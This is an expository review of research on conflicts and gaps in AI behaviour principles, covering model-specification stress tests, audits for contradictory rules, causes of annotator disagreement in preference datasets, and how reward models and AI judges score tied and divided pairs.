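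It also describes them as GPT-4o classified them. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its overall preference, it went against the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o had an advantage because its own judgements defined the consensus. With Claude as the judge, some of these pairs would presumably have moved into other categories. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions assume an "oracle" that applies each principle perfectly, while many principles are too vague to apply without discretion.

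### Stress-testing a published specification

AI companies now publish model specifications, which are much longer than a list of 21 sentences. They set out how a company's models should behave, and companies use them in training and evaluation. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's Constitution.

The Model Spec has an explicit procedure for many conflicts, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues explain in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). Each section has one of five authority levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. If two principles conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. For cases the instructions don't cover, the Spec has defaults that apply when nobody has stated a preference, and rubrics for grey areas. It also has rules on when to ask a clarifying question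 and when to proceed on an assumption. But the authority levels can't settle a conflict between two principles at the same level, so the model has to rely on whatever exceptions, examples or advice on trade-offs the document contains.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in the Model Spec by creating clashes on purpose. They started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that force a trade-off between the two values. For example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph stating that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues also made versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values.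 This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected about 300,000 varied ones.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each value in each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the answers. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high, a level reached if half of the models strongly favour a value and the other half are neutral. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

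Models from different companies could disagree just because the companies have different policies, so Zhang and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. "Fail" in the table includes answers the judges found ambiguous.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each kind) | All five answers pass | Some pass, some fail | All five answers fail |
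|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all violate the principles, there may be no way to comply. In one such scenario, the requested information was risky but could have had a legitimate research use. Helping would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions". Zhang and colleagues trace this contradiction to a gap in the Model Spec, which did not list that risk among its restrictions. An annotator would see a norm clash, but the best remedy might be to add the missing rule.

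Other failures came from vague wording in the principles. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness and another emphasised market forces. Both answers broke the rule about taking an objective point of view. But the question may have no neutral answer, and people can reasonably disagree about what objectivity would require.

If the answers differ a lot but all pass, the rules may be too general to determine which is best. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some offered other safety advice, but the judges found that all of them complied. This is close to a norm gap, although the fuller answers would be better under a principle such as "be helpful".

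Zhang and colleagues distinguished contradiction, vagueness and missing detail by reading examples, so they don't report how common each was. The table is at best a rough guide to this. In scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, all five answers passed more than three times as often as all five failed, which suggests that too little guidance was a more common problem than contradictory guidance. But in 77% of these scenarios the judges accepted some answers and rejected others, and the disagreement there may only mean that some of the models didn't follow the Model Spec.

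The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on about 67–77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Model Spec, not from mistakes.

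### Searching the text for contradictions

According to Xie and colleagues, testing a document through models' behaviour can go wrong in two ways. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, even if the document is perfectly clear. They may also all handle a real contradiction in the same way, so no disagreement reveals it. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of the second problem. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently for the sake of factual accuracy, although the Model Spec also included a principle of presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

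Xie and colleagues therefore audited the text itself, using the Model Spec of August 18, 2026. They split it into 405 rules, each specifying when it applies and what the assistant must then do. They grouped related rules at the same authority level and gave each group to Claude Opus 5. To report an inconsistency, Claude had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules both apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

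After five passes over 32 groups of rules, they had 13 candidates. Two human reviewers confirmed five of them:

| Situation | One rule | The conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to broken code and only code in reply | Don't change what the user didn't ask to change | Code meant for use should run without syntax errors |
| A local law requires leaving something out and forbids mentioning the omission | Obey local law | Tell the user about any legally required omission |
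| A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery | State clearly that violations of basic human rights are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing an objective viewpoint |
| A developer wants only a translation of a false sentence, for a program to read | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
| A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks to hear that they aren't a bad mother | Polite answers are allowed, to avoid making self-image concerns worse | Don't flatter the user |

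Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to OpenAI, whose developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The last case is debatable because one of its rules only permits politeness, so an assistant that declines to flatter the parent doesn't break any rule.

When Xie and colleagues gave Claude the same groups of rules but didn't require it to prove each inconsistency, it reported 221 candidate inconsistencies, of which only three were real. Most of the others disappeared once the reviewers considered an exception, a worked example or the order of authority. Buyl and colleagues' 21 principles have no exceptions or examples, so some of the conflicts they counted might also disappear if the principles were part of a fuller document.

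The audit found five inconsistencies among 405 rules, but it counted an inconsistency only when two rules were both binding, had the same authority and could not be satisfied together. This is a much stricter test than the one for a norm clash, which requires only that principles favour different responses. If a document ranks two principles, they can still clash, but the ranking settles which one an annotator should follow. The audit also didn't look for cases that no rule covers, since it considered only situations in which at least two rules apply.

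Silence is harder to find because there is no passage to point to. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, had some success finding it in technical standards for 5G mobile networks. They imagine a device in a particular state that receives a valid message. If the standard gives no next step, they call it a gap, and if it allows two or more, a fork. A gap needs a new rule, while a fork needs a tighter rule or an explicit way for the devices to agree on which option to use.

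A fork leaves several acceptable actions, similar to the self-defence example, in which different answers all complied. This differs from an unresolved norm clash, where no action satisfies every norm.

With this framework, language models proposed 197 gaps and forks across 36 procedures, and experts accepted 185 of them. Without it, fewer than half of the strongest models' findings were valid, and in about a third the models wrongly reported as a defect a choice that the standard leaves open on purpose. The same mistake would be easy to make with a chatbot's principles, because developers may not mind leaving matters such as word order open. The method also benefits from a formal definition of every valid message. No comparable list exists of everything a user might ask a chatbot, so searching a model specification for gaps as systematically would be much harder.

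### Deciding whether a principle applies

All of these methods assume that someone can say whether a principle applies to a case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this already requires interpretation. A principle can be clear and still leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much weight to give it against others. An annotator who decides that none of the listed principles matters is also making a judgement. Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, in which people partly work out what a general rule means by applying it to particular cases. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to interpret those as well.

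Two of the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, o3 and Claude, read the same request, answer and Model Spec but disagreed. A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The curriculum was acceptable to o3 because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Accuracy therefore clashes with the parent's wishes on Claude's reading but not on o3's, where it gives no reason to refuse.

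This is a good reason not to treat Buyl and colleagues' shares as facts about the datasets alone. It doesn't show that every reading is equally good, and Razeghi doesn't claim that it does. The judges agreed well above chance, and nearly everyone would presumably accept that "support democracy" has no bearing on the choice between aspirin and ibuprofen. Like many useful categories, these may work well in clear cases but poorly near the boundaries. Researchers could test this by having several judges classify the same pairs and reporting how often they agree that a pair is a gap or a clash.

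Razeghi proposes recording why an annotator or a model put one principle above another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision. A label alone isn't enough for that review, because it doesn't show whether the annotator weighed two principles or thought neither mattered.

Razeghi also points out a limit of any study that uses fixed preference pairs. The best response to a clash may be to ask a question, such as how long the headache has lasted. If neither candidate response asks one, the annotator can't choose that option, and the dataset can't show how often a deployed model would ask. A test on fixed responses predicts a model's behaviour well only if the model tends to write similar responses itself. So even a perfect classification of the pairs in HH-RLHF wouldn't show how a chatbot handles gaps and clashes when it writes its own answers.

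## What annotators disagree about

Another way to look for gaps and clashes is to start with the pairs on which annotators gave different answers and ask why they differed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for two datasets with several annotators per pair. (This is Michael Zhang, not the Zhang who stress-tested the Model Spec.)

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The annotators picked the better response or a tie, and said whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted those scores to preferences, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which HelpSteer2's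 developers had left out.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

If two people slightly prefer one wording of the headache advice and two slightly prefer the other, the pair doesn't count as diverging. The definition thus leaves out the mildest disagreements, which probably include many norm gaps. On a stricter count, which requires a significant preference on each side, the shares are 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The order of the two datasets reverses, perhaps because scoring two responses two points apart differs from calling one significantly better.

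### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed. Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This measure is strict, because two people counted as agreeing on a pair only if they listed exactly the same causes. Still, even the people who wrote the list often interpreted a disagreement differently, and the samples were small, so the shares below could easily be off by several percentage points.

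| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example | Looks most like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Whether to give a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | Gap |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | Gap |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | Gap |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | Missing fact about the user |
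| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | Missing fact about the request |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% | Ways to physically discipline a pet | Clash |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% | A garbled sum, which one reply declines and the other tries to interpret | Clash or missing fact |
| Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | Clash |
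| Refuse or refuse | 20% | 0% | Two ways to challenge the premise that Latinos are privileged | Depends on how they differ |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | Neither |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. The four refusal rows probably overlap a lot, since two give the reason for refusing and the other two describe which responses refuse.

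The last column is an inference and isn't part of the taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes themselves, and nobody asked the annotators which principles they had used, if any.

Taste is the clearest case of a gap. Two people can prefer different comic poems without either having a principle that the other rejects. Disagreements about verbosity are harder to classify. One annotator may simply like short replies, another may think a good answer should save the user time, and a third may think it should leave nothing out. If the last two disagree about which reply is better, they have a norm clash, although their votes look the same as a difference in taste.

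"Comply or refuse" is the best candidate for a norm clash, because helpfulness usually favours one response and avoiding harm the other. Disagreements over refusals that differ only in manner are harder to classify. A choice between two polite refusals with different wording could be a norm gap, but if one lectures the user and the other suggests where to get help, several principles may apply.

Underspecified tasks fit neither category well. In one reply to the PostgreSQL prompt, the assistant introduces itself as a database server, while the other reply shows the prompt where a user would type a command. Annotators with identical principles could disagree just because they imagine different users, and asking the user would resolve the disagreement. They could also disagree about how complex an explanation should be, since a physics student and a casual reader need different explanations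 of Schrödinger's cat.

If annotators disagree because some of them missed a mistake in one response, it is clear from the principle of accuracy how to resolve the disagreement. But Zhang and colleagues note that people may also notice the same error and judge its impact differently. Someone who forgives a small mistake in an otherwise excellent answer is weighing accuracy against other things, which is closer to a clash.

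On this reading, gaps cause disagreement much more often than clashes do, but that conclusion depends heavily on what the users asked. Disagreement over safety refusals made up 16% of the cases in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and none of the cases in HelpSteer2. In a dataset about medical or political advice, most disagreements could easily be clashes.

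The taxonomy also has no class for conflicts of principle outside refusals. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give an example from MultiPref in which a user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One reply says no, and the other calls it an open question. Two annotators disagreed about which was better, perhaps because one valued a direct answer and the other honesty about the uncertainty.

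Real differences of opinion are also hard to separate from low confidence or poor work, as *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) points out. That study tracked annotators' mouse movements to see which parts of the responses they read. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement, which is some evidence that skimming isn't the main reason people disagree. Annotators' written explanations also help, but Xu and colleagues report that even these don't fully separate mistakes from legitimate differences.

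### Shared ties and split votes

Suppose two groups of four annotators compare "take an aspirin" with "see a doctor". In the first group, all four choose "tie". In the second, two significantly prefer the aspirin and two significantly prefer the doctor. The average preference is zero in both groups, but Xu and colleagues argue that the shared tie shows indifference or equal value rather than disagreement, while the polarised vote suggests a trade-off between values.

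Telling indifference apart from conflicting values requires a tie option. If four annotators have no preference but must choose, and each tosses a coin, their votes will split 87.5% of the time. A developer who read every split vote as a clash of values would badly overcount them.

Even with a tie option, a split vote doesn't by itself show that values conflict, because people can feel strongly about length or style. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two annotators disagreed over whether a list of blue cocktails should start with an introduction.

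A shared tie doesn't prove a gap either, because torn annotators may also choose "tie". If a serious clash leaves all four annotators torn, the result can be the same unanimous tie they would give two responses that differ only in trivial wording. Shared ties are therefore good evidence that annotators don't disagree with each other, but not that they had no reasons to prefer either response.

How a dataset records ties also matters. In MultiPref, a tie means that an annotator compared the two responses and called them tied. In HelpSteer2, a tie is two equal scores, and an annotator who gives both responses a 4 may still prefer one.

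### Answers without a settled preference

Some annotators may have no stable preference to report. Survey researchers have worried about this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant when they have no opinion.

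*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

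By that definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

These rates are rough. In PRISM, the average difference over all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average, which seems too high. The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores made sense.

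The other three pairs are a better test, because both prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms at 100, but rated a request for essentially the same plan in other technical terms at 0.

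The most direct evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same reply to the same prompt on two occasions and gave ratings at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and sorted them by the most likely explanation.

| Explanation | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | "Hello", answered with a normal greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
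| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

They sorted the cases partly by whether a single criterion applied or several conflicted. A greeting only has to be appropriate, so scores of both 10 and 100 are hard to justify. The reply about Kanye West could reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive another. The non-attitudes therefore resemble norm gaps, and most of the constructed preferences resemble a norm clash within one person.

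The average difference between people's first and repeated answers was nearly the same for both, at 36.5 and 33.1 points. The size of the difference therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether people had no reasons or conflicting ones.

But the sorting relied on the researchers' judgement, and they took the type of content into account, so it is not very surprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM as a whole. Annotators were also scoring single replies, and someone may use a 100-point scale differently from day to day yet still make the same choice whenever they see two replies side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete replies can be a more direct task than answering the survey questions that Converse studied.

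Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as an explanation. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just symmetric noise around a common average. They may be right, but part of the difference could come from the scale, since an annotator who gives nearly every prompt a score of 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent.

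Some labels probably express no settled preference. These studies don't show what share of ordinary preference labels are like this, or whether removing those labels would produce a better reward model.

### Disagreement after clearer guidelines

A new rule can fill a norm gap, but clearer instructions may not help much when good reasons conflict. One could therefore try to tell gaps from clashes by improving the guidelines and seeing which disagreements remain.

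*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) shows how much clarification can help annotators give the intended answer. The researchers asked crowd workers simple questions about images, such as "Is there a toy dog in this image?" One worker had pointed out that "toy dog" can mean a small breed, like a Chihuahua, as well as a child's toy. For each question, the researchers chose two meanings and measured how often workers' answers matched the intended one. Some workers got no examples, some random examples, and some a list of tricky categories with the correct label for each.

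| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Tricky categories labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: wolves and foxes count too | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: real animals that look like dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
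| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Telling workers how to label the tricky categories helped in all six tasks. Workers also generalised from the examples, so a short list of rulings can settle cases it doesn't mention. In the task where wolves and foxes counted as dogs, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100% after workers learned how to label a few other tricky categories.

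The study also shows that annotators can agree even when instructions are unclear. With random examples, the majority of nine workers missed the intended meaning on ambiguous images in two of the six tasks, and most of them made the same wrong guess.

Other disagreements remain after much more careful preparation. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets using guidelines from commercial annotation work. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items per dataset and asked about anything unclear. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Then five annotators independently labelled each of 1,500 items per dataset.

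At least four of the five annotators agreed on 90% of items when judging whether an image matched a text, but on only 45% when sorting social media posts into 15 categories. The social media task had the longest guidelines, at more than 27,000 characters. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across the seven datasets. These figures come only from the final round, so they measure the disagreement that remained after the revision but not how much the revision removed.

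Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement reflects hard cases, not unclear rules, because only about 1% of items had no agreement at all. This argument is weaker than it looks because three of the seven tasks had only two or three categories, so five annotators could not have given five different answers however vague the rules were.

One of their examples is a payment to a business called "Leisure Tea House". Three annotators labelled it "Food & Dining" and two labelled it "Culture & Leisure". The guidelines put beverages in the first category and leisure venues in the second, so both rules apply and favour different labels. This fits the definition of a norm clash, except that the annotators were labelling a bill, not choosing between two responses. A line in the guidelines saying that tea houses count as dining would settle every such case.

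In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. They had the same instructions, and the researchers had calibrated them on the same rubric, but their agreement was very poor. The intraclass correlations for the eight factors were between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable level.

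The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. A response that immediately refers someone to a crisis line could score well under the first approach and poorly under the second.

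This looks much more like a clash than the tea house does, and the interviews are better evidence of that than the votes alone. But the study has only three raters, and some of the difference in scores could come from one psychiatrist marking more strictly than another. The study also doesn't show that the disagreement would persist under every possible rule. The rubric specified what to assess, but evidently didn't lead the psychiatrists to agree on how to prioritize safety and engagement.

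The researchers could have added the rule "any response to a suicidal user must give a crisis line first, and any that does not gets the lowest score". The psychiatrists could all have followed it, and their scores would probably have been much closer. But the one who worries about losing the person's trust would still have had the same reason to worry. The rule would have settled the clash by imposing one answer, and the labels would no longer show that the psychiatrists had disagreed.

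Pradhan and colleagues' results suggest that annotators follow a requester's rulings. Workers reached 91% accuracy whether or not the researchers counted wolves as dogs, so a requester can get reliable answers under either rule. Disagreement that disappears after a new rule may therefore have come from a norm gap, a vague instruction or a norm clash that someone decided.

Disagreement that persists after a new rule is added isn't necessarily a clash. The rule may be vague, annotators may be making mistakes, or the text may be ambiguous. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) discusses a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. If a company "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, some readers infer that there is already a waiting list, and others don't. Better instructions can fix disagreements caused by incomplete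 guidelines, but may not resolve this kind. Jayaweera and Dorr say there is no established method for telling these two kinds of disagreement apart, or for telling either from differences in annotators' behaviour.

Looking at what the new rule does would be more informative. A rule about whether to use headings supplies a standard where there was none, while a rule that safety comes before engagement ranks two standards that annotators were already using. Researchers could also ask annotators, after they have applied the rule, whether the losing response still had something important in its favour. Most people would presumably say no about two ways of formatting a comparison of hot pots, but at least one of the psychiatrists might well say yes about the crisis line.

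## What trained reward models and AI judges do with ties and divided cases

In theory, the best-fitting margin is zero both for pairs that annotators consider tied and for pairs that split them evenly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues measured what trained reward models do with such pairs. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest.

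### Margins on agreed, tied and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of each kind of model on majority labels, which combine the annotators' answers on a pair into a single answer. They trained another version on all labels, with each annotator's answer as a separate training example. Most of the models used Bradley-Terry. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a regression model, which predicts the score from 1 to 5 that annotators would give a response.

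The test pairs fell into these groups:

- **Agreed preferences:** no annotator rejected the response that the majority chose.
- **Agreed ties:** most annotators rated the two responses as equal.
- **Divided pairs:** the diverging pairs, on which the disagreement went beyond ties and slight preferences.
- **Strongly divided pairs:** the divided pairs with a significant preference on each side.

For the Bradley-Terry models, the table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. This number can't fall below 0.5, and it measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. The last column shows the average difference between the two predicted scores. The numbers in brackets are the pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

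| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels | HelpSteer2, regression on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences (127; 298) | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.676 |
| Agreed ties (141; 117) | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.340 |
| Divided (178; 147) | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Strongly divided (74; 69) | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
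| All test pairs (500; 576) | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.565 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed preferences, and it was most confident on the strongly divided pairs. These probabilities correspond to margins of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 0.7 for agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the divided pairs fell between the ties and the agreed preferences, usually closer to the preferences. Some rows have so few pairs that differences of two or three hundredths could easily be chance. But the ties had the smallest margins in every column, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

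In these models, small margins were more typical of ties, and many divided pairs were scored as clear wins. A developer who looked for difficult cases by checking for small margins would therefore miss many of the divided ones. If gaps and clashes both got level scores, as in the theory, the developer could find both this way but would still have to tell them apart. The evidence about norm gaps and norm clashes is indirect, because annotators often divide over length or format, and some of the ties they agree on may come from annotators who each felt torn.

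Training on all labels reduced the models' confidence on every group, but it barely helped them tell divided pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, average confidence fell from 76.2% to 64.7%. This was about right on average, since the responses the model scored higher matched annotators' choices 64.8% of the time. But the model was just as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The model trained on majority labels had the same problem and was also too confident overall, since its accuracy was only 66.3%.

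### Small margins as a warning sign

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a developer could use small margins to pick out pairs for human review. They measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly drawn, strongly divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly drawn pair that is not strongly divided. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

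Using small margins to flag divided pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Agreed ties may be part of the reason, because a rule that flags small margins will flag many ties first, and these are false alarms if the test counts them among the pairs that aren't divided. Zhang and colleagues mention only agreed preferences when they describe false alarms, but the HelpSteer2 averages suggest that ties counted too. The Bradley-Terry models were less confident on strongly divided pairs than on agreed preferences, and that difference alone should have raised the score above 0.5.

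Whichever pairs it included, the test measured how well the models identified divided pairs in general, but did not separately measure whether they could tell divided pairs from ties.

### Why divided pairs get confident scores

Majority labels are one cause, because they record a three-to-one vote simply as a win. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also notes that two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair in MultiPref, and that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts' "majority" view therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half of the dataset.

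In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels with ones trained on vote shares, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and newer preference data. The models trained on vote shares gave smaller margins. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, they also measured the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), on a separate benchmark of human preferences. The model scored 0.236 when trained on vote shares and 0.295 when trained on majority labels. The majority-label version picked the preferred response 57.1% of the time, but its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always predicting 50%.

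*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar problem in classifiers trained on majority labels, which were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive language. The paper only hypothesizes that this extends to reward models.

Lost votes can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' models gave similar margins to agreed and divided pairs even when trained on every vote. Another plausible cause is that a reward model learns a general preference for some features of answers. If longer answers win most comparisons in the training data, the model will tend to score a 356-word answer well above a 53-word one, even on a pair where annotators disagree about which length is better. The same could happen with formatting, or with complying instead of refusing.

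This would also explain why ties get smaller margins. Two responses that nearly everyone considers equal are probably similar in length, format and content, so general preferences about these features would barely separate their scores. The margin would then partly measure how much two responses differ in ways that usually matter, whether or not people agree about that particular pair. Researchers could test this by comparing agreed and divided pairs with the same difference in length, but Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

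Some of the models' confidence may also be justified. If three of four annotators choose the same response, perhaps 75% of all annotators would, and the best-fitting margin is then about 1.1 rather than zero. But a divided pair should usually get a smaller margin than a pair on which everyone agrees, and the models often didn't give it one.

### AI judges

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same test pairs to an AI judge. They used the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark, and this prompt allows the judge to declare a tie. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

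| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge's results on MultiPref closely resemble those of the reward models. It named a winner much less often on ties, but as often on divided pairs as on agreed preferences. On HelpSteer2 the contrast is weaker, and the difference between ties and divided pairs could be due to chance. A tie option is therefore not enough to stop a judge from naming a winner when people disagree.

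The judge also tended to take the same side from case to case. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is often a norm clash, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that did not. Refusals that criticised the user also won more often than they lost (65% to 25%), while refusals that only said the chatbot could not help lost 71% of the time.

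Clarifying questions also scored badly. Zhang and colleagues had the judge score individual responses to ambiguous requests from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. Responses that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. Covering several meanings may sometimes be better, but a chatbot whose developers want it to ask first would lose points for following their policy.

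These results fit the idea that a general taste produces confident verdicts on divided pairs, at least in judges. They don't show that the judge is wrong to favour compliance, since the annotators disagreed about the right answer. But a developer who trains on the judge's labels adopts its answer to the clash, possibly without knowing that a clash existed.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict how much people's opinions of a response vary. Zhang and colleagues built a mean-and-variance model, which describes the reward for each response with a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the expected reward, and its width (the standard deviation) represents how much annotators differ.

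To compare A with B, the model calculates the probability of each possible difference between their rewards. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and 1.5 or more as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves to make these probabilities match the annotators' answers.

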